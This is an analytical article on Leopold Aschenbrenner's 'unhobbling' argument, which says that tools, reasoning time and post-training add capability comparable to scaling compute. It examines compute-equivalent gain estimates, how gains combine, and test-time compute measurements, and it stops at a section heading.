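# The unhobbling argument: large capability gains from removing constraints on existing AI models

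## The 2024 argument and the terms it uses

"Unhobbling" means changing an existing AI model, or the way people run it, so that it does more than it does by default. Examples include giving a model a web browser and letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. The word comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays about the decade ahead in AI, published on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thought it "strikingly plausible" that one would exist by 2027. Two months after the essays came out, Trent Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024)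 that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Much of the forecast rests on two familiar trends, bigger training runs and better algorithms, and unhobbling is the third part. Aschenbrenner argued that the models of 2024 already had much of the raw intelligence needed for office work, that fixable constraints kept them from applying it, and that removing such constraints improves capability roughly as much as scaling up training. "Constraints" here means a lack of tools, memory, reasoning time or training, not safety restrictions such as a model's refusal to help build a weapon.

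### Basic terms

A large language model is a program that predicts text, which it reads and writes in tokens (words or fragments of words). In pre-training, developers run a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a neural network and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it gets good at predicting the next token. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it gets, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all later training. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

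Compute is the amount of calculation used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The totals grow so fast that it is easier to count factors of ten, called orders of magnitude (OOMs). A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and half an OOM is about a threefold increase.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, a lab that adopts it and keeps its training compute the same gains one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. Multiplying factors means adding OOMs, so a hundredfold increase in training compute and a tenfold gain from algorithms add up to three OOMs.

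### Counting the OOMs

In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counted the OOMs separating two models of known ability and projected the same distance forward. He likened GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler. He admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect, but the forecast depends on it to translate OOMs into ability. Another jump of the same size, starting from a smart high-schooler, might end at the level of a PhD or an expert.

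He also needed to show that the jump was predictable, so he cited a long run of benchmark results. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models got about 5% right in 2021, about 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024. The test's creators had expected that bigger models alone would not reach such scores.

He used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, to put the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times. That is 3.5 to 4 OOMs in four years, well above the long-run trend of about half an OOM a year. He attributed the faster growth to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when developers moved from a small experiment to a whole existing data centre. He thought another two OOMs by the end of 2027 were very likely and three were plausible. Two OOMs would mean a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars.

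The evidence on algorithms is more limited. In image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods, the compute needed for a given performance fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with more uncertainty, partly because the leading labs had stopped publishing. Aschenbrenner attributed only one to two OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to algorithms, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022.

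| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4 (2023–2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute, both together | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | No figure (base model to chatbot) | No figure (chatbot to agent) |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of a 100,000-fold scale-up, or five OOMs, is a little more aggressive than the trends behind it. At half an OOM a year each, compute and algorithms together add four OOMs in four years, or about 10,000-fold. If algorithms supply two OOMs, hardware has to supply three to reach five. Aschenbrenner called two OOMs from hardware very likely but three only plausible, so on the trends alone, 100,000-fold would be the optimistic case.

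### What counts as unhobbling

This scheme counts a better algorithm as efficiency if it yields a better base model for the same compute, and as unhobbling if it gets more out of an existing base model. The line between the two is blurry. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a summary by a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the possibility of double counting, since some of the efficiency gains might come from unhobbling techniques. This concern doesn't apply to the image-recognition trend, because those techniques are specific to language models. It applies more to Aschenbrenner's inference of efficiency gains from the falling price of models that score as well as GPT-4, because those models had all gone through post-training.

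Aschenbrenner illustrates the idea by imagining a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Almost anyone would do badly, and would do much better with a scratchpad. Until about 2022, people used language models without the equivalent of a scratchpad. Then researchers found that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, made it much better at maths. He estimated that this was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems.

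Aschenbrenner listed five other past fixes, two of which change the model's weights. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned base models into chatbots by training them towards the answers people preferred. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, raters liked a small model with RLHF about as much as a model over 100 times larger without it. That comparison measures preference, and raters will prefer a small model that answers the question to a larger one that rambles, even if the larger one is more capable. The other fix is further post-training, which raised GPT-4's scores after its release from about 50% to 72% on MATH and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

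Scaffolding and tools don't change a model's weights. A scaffold is the program around a model that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and determines when to call it again. It might have one copy of a model draft a plan, another propose solutions and a third criticise them. Aschenbrenner cited the older GPT-3.5, which with scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it on a set of short coding problems, and Devin, an early coding agent. By then, ChatGPT could also use tools to browse the web and run code.

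The remaining item is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Aschenbrenner argued that a small model given 100,000 tokens of relevant material can outperform a much larger one given 4,000.

Researchers usually call such techniques post-training enhancements, a slightly misleading name because prompts and tools involve no training. These techniques have become more important since 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). The finding does not include the size of this increase.

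### The hobbles that remained, and the path to an agent

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought models were still badly hobbled in five ways. They had no long-term memory. They could use a computer only through a few limited tools. They mostly did not think before answering, so asking for an essay was like asking a person to hand in their first stream of words. They could hold a short exchange but could not work independently for a week and then deliver a report. They had no specific knowledge of the user or the user's company.

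His remedy had three parts, which together were supposed to turn a chatbot into an agent, meaning a model that works within a scaffold and takes a series of actions towards a goal.

He called one of these constraints the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or met the team. The employee becomes useful after a month, but a model with a very long context window might take in the same background almost at once.

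Another was test-time compute, the compute a model uses while answering rather than during training. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human thought. He asked what it could do with millions. Drawing on results from a board game, he guessed that four more OOMs of test-time compute might be worth about three OOMs of pre-training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This was his only OOM figure for a future unhobbling, and he made it conditional on language models behaving like game-playing programs.

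He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to make plans and catch its own errors, because it already had most of the raw ability. But in a footnote to the same passage, he conceded that the skill will require a new kind of training, since the internet has very few records of someone's complete train of thought over a month of work.

He thought the last ingredient, using a computer, was the most straightforward. A model able to see a screen and operate it as a person does could join video calls, send email, read shared documents and use ordinary software without developers connecting each tool separately.

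The result would be what Aschenbrenner called a drop-in remote worker, an agent that a company could bring on like a new employee and that could finish a big project alone over the equivalent of weeks. He did not think unhobbling existing models would be enough, and wrote that it would probably take base models somewhat better than GPT-4, though possibly not much better.

### How strong the claim was

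The unhobbling claim was less precise than readers have tended to remember. Aschenbrenner introduced unhobbling as the hardest of the three drivers to quantify, though "no less important". After listing the past fixes, he wrote that they were hard to place on a single scale with compute and algorithms, but that the gains were huge, "at least on a roughly similar magnitude". A chart in the PDF edition of *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows unhobbling beside the other two drivers, captioned "Rough illustration". He never gave unhobbling a number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) in his count.

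*Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with an estimate of about two orders of magnitude (OOMs) for past unhobbling, a figure that does not appear in his text. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, includes unhobbling in the projected three to six OOMs, although he counted it in addition to them. The difference matters to anyone checking the forecast, because if unhobbling is part of the total, strong progress in agents could hide a shortfall in hardware.

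His wording also varies between editions. On the website, unhobbling "is what actually enabled these models to become useful"; in the PDF, it is "a huge part" of what did. In the chapter, he states without qualification that the world is on course for AGI by 2027, then warns a few lines later that the error bars are large. He attaches no probabilities to any of these claims.

He named several ways his forecast could be wrong. Developers might run out of training text. Meta's Llama 3 had already used about 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, has only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. The decade-long trends might break. Unhobbling might also achieve less than he hoped, producing "expert chatbots" instead of the coworkers he expected. On the other hand, a simple fix for long reasoning could bring AGI even earlier than he forecast. In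 an addendum, he noted that unhobblings are "likely finite", unlike a trend that can be extended indefinitely.

He was even more cautious in conversation. On the day the essays came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why long, deliberate reasoning should be an easy win when evolution had taken so long to produce it. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he answered that pre-training gives models a great head start, that the rest "won't be trivial", and that it might take anywhere from six months to three years. Three years from June 2024 is the middle of 2027, so the slow end of his range would take up most of the time the forecast allowed.

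### Four claims in one argument

The argument runs together four claims that can be true or false separately.

Claim 1 is that fixes made up to 2024 improved models as much as scale-ups did. It would be supported if models with the fixes matched models trained on far more compute across many kinds of task. How large the gain must be is unclear, because Aschenbrenner compared unhobbling with two drivers of very different size, compute at 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and algorithms at one to two. He cited an Epoch AI survey that estimated the typical enhancement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, a measure called compute-equivalent gain. That is 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs for one technique, about the size of the algorithmic gains. Matching the growth in compute would require the gains from several techniques to add up, and they may not, since two techniques can correct the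 same mistakes. Gains that shrink when techniques are combined, or that appear on one benchmark but not another, would count against the claim.

Claim 2 is that the ability was already latent in the model and took little compute to unlock. The clearest support is a model that fails at a task, then succeeds when given only a better prompt. A short burst of training, too small to have taught the skill from nothing, would also count. Tools are an awkward case because some of the ability of a model with a calculator is in the calculator, and Aschenbrenner's definition of unhobbling covers both unlocking latent abilities and adding tools. A fix that takes a great deal of new training would be evidence against the claim. Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobbling often uses only a fraction of the compute of pre-training, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) quotes Sutskever,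 a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that companies by then used more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. This is weak evidence, since Sutskever's source was what people say on Twitter, but if it is right, "unlocking" is a poor description of reinforcement learning at that scale.

Claim 3 is the forecast that longer reasoning, long context and computer use will turn chatbots into agents by the end of 2027. As of December 2026, about a year remains. The forecast will have come true if a company can brief an agent like a new hire and leave it alone with a project for weeks, but not if a person still has to check and redirect it every few hours. Aschenbrenner told Patel that there were two paths to agents. Scaling could make each step more reliable until long chains of steps stop breaking, or the model could learn to stop, plan and correct itself. If agents arrive mostly through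 scaling, the date could be right and the argument about unhobbling wrong.

Claim 4 is that the gains arrive as step-changes. Aschenbrenner applied the phrase to usefulness and applications, and expected the underlying models to improve smoothly with each OOM, so a smooth trend on an ability test does not refute him directly. The claim would gain support if what people can get done with models rose suddenly above the earlier trend when a fix arrived, and lose support if usefulness kept to that trend. The result can depend on the measure, because a pass-or-fail score may jump while a finer score rises steadily. Aschenbrenner made this point in a footnote defending scaling, where he wrote that with the right metric there is almost always a consistent trend. He also predicted a jump in economic value, but attributed it to companies being slow to adopt the earlier models.

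## Measuring an improvement in units of training compute

Claim 1 compares improvements as different as a better prompt and a bigger data centre, so it needs a unit that fits both. Benchmark scores don't work, since five points on a maths test and five points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. The survey behind Aschenbrenner's figure of 5 to 30, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), used training compute instead. For each technique, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much more compute a developer would have had to use in pre-training to get the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG.

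### How the calculation works

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Find C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a plain model would need five times the compute, the CEG is 5, or 0.7 OOMs.

The third step causes most of the difficulty because developers rarely train a plain model of exactly the matching size. Davidson and colleagues used only scores from other researchers' papers. When a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it, they took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's as a minimum estimate of the gain.

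Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple example. Google trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute grew in proportion to size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 62-billion model did better with a chain of thought than the 540-billion model did without one. That makes the gain equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute (540/62). The prompt needed no training, but writing out the reasoning made each answer take up to ten times as much compute.

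Where no such pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues estimated C′ from a curve. One case involves a verifier, a second model that rates candidate answers so that the system can submit the best one. Developers had trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. OpenAI researchers instead paid people to mark every step of the reasoning, and accuracy on maths problems rose by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 72%, 20 points above the smaller model's 52%. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

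The same rule works in OOMs. If a score rises by *m* points for every OOM of training compute, an enhancement that adds *d* points is worth *d*/*m* OOMs, and the CEG is 10^(*d*/*m*). In the verifier case, a factor of 200 is 2.3 OOMs, so *m* is about 8.7 points and the 8-point improvement is worth 0.92 OOMs. The result depends as much on how well scaling works on that test (*m*) as on the size of the improvement (*d*).

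### What the survey found

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen examples, some of which involved tools. A small model that learned to call a calculator and a search engine improved on certain tests as much as it would have with more than 20 times the training compute, but it gained nothing on translation. Most of the other examples appear below.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pre-training compute) | Running cost (multiple of normal) |
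|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one group of language tests, about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Verifier trained on every step | About 8 on maths problems, on top of an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 |
| Six changes to AlphaCode, a coding system | About 6 on coding problems | 0.45% | Under 2 |
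| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on coding problems | 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on two maths-heavy tests, about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | 1 |
| Instruction training with human feedback | Over 3,900 on human ratings, over 130 on three tests, nothing on many others | 0.31% | 1 |

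Fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the compute of pre-training, and sometimes under 0.01%, which is good evidence for the part of Claim 2 that says unlocking takes few resources. But these figures leave out human labour and the compute needed to run the model afterward. The step-by-step verifier needed about 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. A verifier that picks among 100 answers takes very little compute to train but multiplies the compute for every answer by 200, so part of the gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. Davidson and colleagues found that the techniques with the largest gains tended to need more resources, either up front or each time the model is used.

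Davidson and colleagues report that most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Aschenbrenner's "5-30x" matches Epoch AI's web summary of the survey, which gives 5 to 30 as the typical range "for relevant benchmarks", though a line under the title of the same page gives 5 to 20. The difference between 20 and 30 is small, less than 0.2 OOMs. It matters more that the benchmarks are "relevant", meaning that each figure comes from the kind of test the technique was meant to improve. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues also generally used the highest gain among the pairs of models they could compare.

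Extra pre-training, by contrast, tends to improve nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues say that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. So the 5-to-30 range supports only the claim that single fixes have matched large scale-ups on the tasks they suit, which is weaker than Claim 1.

### Where the measure breaks

Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, processed to preserve their mathematical notation. On the MATH competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain was equivalent to more than 67 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores to estimate the exact multiple and got 1,700. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer,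 the estimate rose to 1,200,000. That is just over six orders of magnitude, more than Aschenbrenner's estimate of the total growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Davidson and colleagues called some of these numbers implausibly high and attributed them to the straight-line assumption. If a technique adds 20 points to a score and scaling adds ten points per OOM, the technique is worth two OOMs. If scaling adds only two points per OOM, the same 20 points are worth ten. A test on which bigger models barely improve will make a useful fix look enormous. On the two easier tests, the same fine-tuning came out at 5. The Minerva result is still impressive, since it means the fine-tuning did something that extra ordinary pre-training did slowly or not at all, but it does not show a millionfold increase in general ability.

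The InstructGPT figures have a different problem because OpenAI trained the model to do well on the same ratings used to measure the gain. Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved those ratings by more than a 30-fold scale-up would have, and RLHF then added more than a further 130-fold scale-up would have. Multiplying the two gives the 3,900 in the table. On most of the other language tests, the gain was small or zero. The gain was largest on three tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, where a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the plain 175-billion GPT-3, a gain of more than 130-fold. The technique that turned base models into chatbots was therefore worth more than three OOMs, more than two, or none, depending on the test.

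Chain of thought is the most important case for Aschenbrenner, who valued it at more than a tenfold increase in training compute on maths and reasoning. The figure of 9 is based on PaLM, and Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. This made scaling look less effective, and so made the prompt look more effective. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer Anthropic models, which they expected to be closer to the ideal balance of size and text. At 52 billion parameters, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests.

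The eighth test, a set of algebra word problems, gave a meaningless 0.05 because the 175-billion-parameter model happened to do worse on it than the 52-billion-parameter one. Yet chain of thought raised the larger model's score on that test by more than ten points. The newer data are therefore weak evidence against a tenfold gain on maths. They do count against treating it as a general gain, because the prompt was worth at most 0.3 OOMs on the other seven tests, which covered areas such as common sense and reading.

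Some comparisons are also between models from different families. To estimate the value of fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations, Davidson and colleagues compared Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft had trained this way, with ChatGPT, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. They reasoned that ChatGPT had used between 4 and 24 times as much compute as Orca and took the middle of that range, which gave the estimate of "about 10". Only two of their thirteen estimates had this weakness. Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations can't improve the best existing model, since it needs a better one as teacher.

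The measure gives no figure for the biggest changes. A plain language model cannot run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft, however much text it was trained on, so no C′ exists to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues gave no gain for most scaffolding programs, either for this reason or because they lacked data. The exceptions came from one elaborate agent program, on two tests that a plain model can also take. On a coding test, GPT-3.5 inside the program beat GPT-4 without it, for a gain of more than 10. On a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues estimated the program's gain over a simpler agent at about 400, but they relied on a line through only two data points and called the estimate very uncertain. They thought comparing agent programs with each other was more promising, but found little data for it. The measure works worst for the step from chatbot to agent, which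 Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on most.

Davidson and colleagues accept that any single estimate is noisy, but they argue that together the estimates show gains equivalent to one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by many of the estimates. Researchers pick tests that suit their technique, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with a bigger model when the result is favorable. However, many of the figures are minimums, so the true gain on a given test could be larger.

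### Do the units mean anything?

Some critics of Aschenbrenner reject the accounting altogether. They point out that he applies OOMs to computing power, to algorithms and at times to ability itself, and they question what the total measures. They accept that chain of thought and scaffolding make models better, but they see no reason to think that such fixes multiply a model's ability or that the gains will continue at an exponential rate.

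The best reply is that the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) does define the unit. An unhobbling gain of one order of magnitude (OOM) means that a plain model would have needed ten times the training compute to do as well. For chain of thought on GSM8K, such a claim can be checked by comparing two PaLM models, and it would be false if the larger model, without chain of thought, had scored higher.

That answers the complaint that the unit is undefined, but the exchange rate is still unstable, as Minerva's 5 and 1,700 show. Estimates of progress in pre-training avoid some of this instability because researchers can use the model's error in predicting the next token as a yardstick throughout. Unhobbling has no equivalent because it covers prompts, calculators, cleaned data and human ratings, which help with different tasks and have little in common except that developers apply them after pre-training.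 Giving a single number for the whole category requires deciding which tasks count and how much, which Aschenbrenner never did.

### Adding the gains up

If gains multiplied in full, three techniques each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would together be equivalent to a 125- to 27,000-fold increase, or 2.1 to 4.4 orders of magnitude. The top of that range exceeds the 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude by which training compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues doubted that gains multiply in full, since the products soon become absurd, but they had too little data to say how much is lost when techniques overlap.

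AlphaCode offers a small test of how the gains from several changes combine. DeepMind added six changes to the system one after another. A model with about a billion parameters solved 6.7% of coding problems with none of them and 12.2% with all six, though the score fell at three of the six steps. A 300-million-parameter model with all the changes narrowly beat the larger model without them, which had used about six times the compute. If each change had been equivalent to five times the training compute and the gains had multiplied, the total would have been over 15,000 times. The comparison is a little unfair, because these changes refined a system that was already elaborate, and the first fix to a system probably helps more than the sixth.

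The most systematic attempt to add up the gains was *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos (March 2024). They tried to estimate how much more capable a stolen or openly released model would become as people kept finding new techniques for it. They started from the survey's figures, added several more techniques, and reduced the gains to what they guessed would hold on an average task. For instance, if a technique seemed to help with only two of five kinds of task, they counted about two-fifths of its gain.

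They then gave each technique an exponent for how well it combines with earlier ones. An exponent of 1 means the gains multiply in full, and 0 means the new technique adds nothing. For chain of thought they used a gain of 3, a compromise between the PaLM figure and the newer ones, and an exponent of 0.5. The solved-examples prompt already had a gain of 26, so the total for prompting became 26 × 3^0.5, or 45. By October 2023 their totals were 169 for training data, 161 for methods of choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

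To combine the five, they left the largest total unchanged, raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on, then multiplied the results. With the totals above, this gives about 45,000, or 4.7 OOMs. Multiplying the totals without these exponents would give almost nine OOMs. The line through their estimates rises by one OOM a year, twice the long-run rate that Aschenbrenner used for training compute.

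Taken at face value, that result would more than support Claim 1, but the 0.6 is a judgement. Replacing it with 0.3 gives 3.1 OOMs from the same totals. The draft also raises the total for data techniques from 30 to 134 at an entry with an exponent of zero, which should have left the total unchanged under the draft's own rules. Without that increase, the combined figure falls to about 4.3 OOMs.

Lifland and colleagues were open about the guesswork. They presented the document as groundwork for experiments, and their main conclusion was that the existing data are insufficient. One result did support multiplying gains together. They had expected one agent program to make an earlier one redundant, but on a question-answering test the gains from the two combined almost in full.

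### Looking for a yearly rate

An audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, posted online in June 2025, estimated the gain from unhobbling at 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9. The estimate drew on results from the previous twelve months. Methods that change the model through training, such as reinforcement learning on chains of thought, seemed to give a gain of two to five times. Scaffolds and tools at the time of use added a further gain of one to three times when they worked, and sometimes made performance worse.

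Those ranges multiply to a gain of 2 to 15 times, or 0.3 to 1.2 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 0.7. The published 0.56 must therefore include a discount for overlap and failures, but the author does not show its size. Some of the inputs are also not compute multipliers. For example, the author describes a DeepSeek model's improvement from 15.6% to 71.0% on a maths exam after reinforcement learning as a 4.5-fold jump. That increase in score may be equivalent to far more or far less than 4.5 times the training compute, and the third step of the CEG calculation is needed to determine which.

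The audit presents its result of 0.56 as agreeing with a forecast by Aschenbrenner, whom it quotes as predicting roughly half an OOM a year from unhobbling. That quotation does not appear in the chapter of Situational Awareness that counts the OOMs, which gives yearly rates for compute and algorithms but none for unhobbling. He made no forecast for unhobbling in those units, so the 0.56 cannot confirm one.

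Another source for half an OOM a year is an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improves threefold a year, which Epoch AI lists in a 2026 newsletter post on how fast AI software improves. Anthropic gave no reasoning for the estimate. Epoch AI knew of no better-founded trend for post-training, because labs publish too little about the compute they spend on it.

Other yearly figures combine post-training with other kinds of progress. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland, the first author of the 2024 forecast, estimated total software progress at about 6.3 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, compared with the standard estimate of about three times a year for pre-training up to 2023. These two numbers measure different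 things, so the difference can't simply be credited to post-training. The MIRI figure tracks the model that needs the least training compute to reach a level of ability that other models may already have reached. A developer can reduce that compute by training on a stronger model's output, and the compute used to train the stronger model then isn't counted, as with Orca.

### When the gain depends on the size of the model

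All of these rates rely on a simple picture, set out in the 2026 Epoch AI post, in which ability plotted against the logarithm of training compute forms a rising line. Better software moves the line to the left, so a developer can reach the same ability with less compute. A single multiplier can describe this gain only if the new line runs parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the model.

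*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, replaces the single multiplier with a function *f*(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/*f*(C) matches the old method with compute C. They measured it by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, which it replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000, though that extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

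The experiments concern pre-training, but the benefits of post-training enhancements also depend on model size. Chain of thought usually helped the larger PaLM models more, and small models gained little from solved examples in the prompt. According to the Epoch AI post, RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2, although they became very important at the scale of GPT-4. This complicates Aschenbrenner's division of progress into three separate drivers. If an enhancement adds nothing to a small model but is worth ten times the training compute on a large one, some of its value comes from the scale-up, and crediting both in full counts that part twice.

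Davidson and colleagues had hoped that others would replace their second-hand estimates with controlled experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports one, again on pre-training. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a cut-down GPT-2 of about 165 million parameters with and without several well-known improvements. Three improvements that help at any size were together equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute. The paper behind the post, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), distinguishes these from compute-dependent advances, which help large models but do little for small ones or even hurt them. The main example is the Transformer, equivalent to 10 to 50 times the compute at scale. Josephson's team did not test chain of thought, retrieval or fine-tuning, so the result gives a scale for comparison but does not test the survey's estimates.

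The newest estimate for a post-training enhancement is less controlled but uses a better curve. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) examines o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It fits the scores of OpenAI's earlier models with an S-shaped curve, which suits percentages better than a straight line because scores flatten out near 0 and 100. From this curve, it estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point, would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on the GPQA science questions. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

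The pairings are partly guesswork because developers rarely say which model they started from. There is better evidence that the improvement is broad. Only about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection with scores for both kinds of model showed essentially no gain, whereas many of the techniques in the 2023 survey had helped with a narrow set of tasks. However, the tests lean towards questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning training best.

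Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the longer answers by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The newer version had a thinking mode that users could switch off. With the mode off, it showed about half of the total improvement. The other half came from letting the model think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times longer. A tenfold gain would therefore split into a roughly threefold gain from each.

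## Longer reasoning before answering

Longer reasoning was the only future fix whose value Aschenbrenner estimated in orders of magnitude, so it offers the best chance to check his forecast against measurements. He called the gap between the few hundred tokens of reasoning that GPT-4 could use and the millions it might use a "test-time compute overhang". Longer context windows had not closed the gap, because they mostly helped models read long texts and did little to stop them getting stuck or going off course when writing them.

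### Tokens as working time

To show how large the overhang might be, Aschenbrenner converted tokens into human working time, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The last column of the table shows the result for each range.

| Tokens of reasoning | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Extra test-time compute | Range at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
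| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in 2024) | 1 to 10 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM | 10 to 100 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs | 1.7 to 17 hours |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs | 0.4 to 4 workweeks |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs | 4 to 42 workweeks |

The arithmetic is correct. At 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and three million tokens come to about three months of work. But treating a model's token as a word of human thought is doubtful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how many tokens AI agents use on tasks of known length. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task.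 At Aschenbrenner's rate, these tasks would take 100, 6,000 and 240,000 tokens.

These figures are only a rough guide, because they are rounded and rise faster than the curve AISI fitted to its data. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack, gives a more exact comparison. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, or 120,000 tokens at Aschenbrenner's rate, but no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, 250 times as many. Some of the difference arises because AISI's budgets generally count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent rereads a lot of its own history as it works.

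Models did reach millions of tokens, but that let them complete hours of work, not months. When AISI raised the token budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. At 100 tokens a minute, 50 million tokens would be four years of full-time work.

### The exchange rate from a board game

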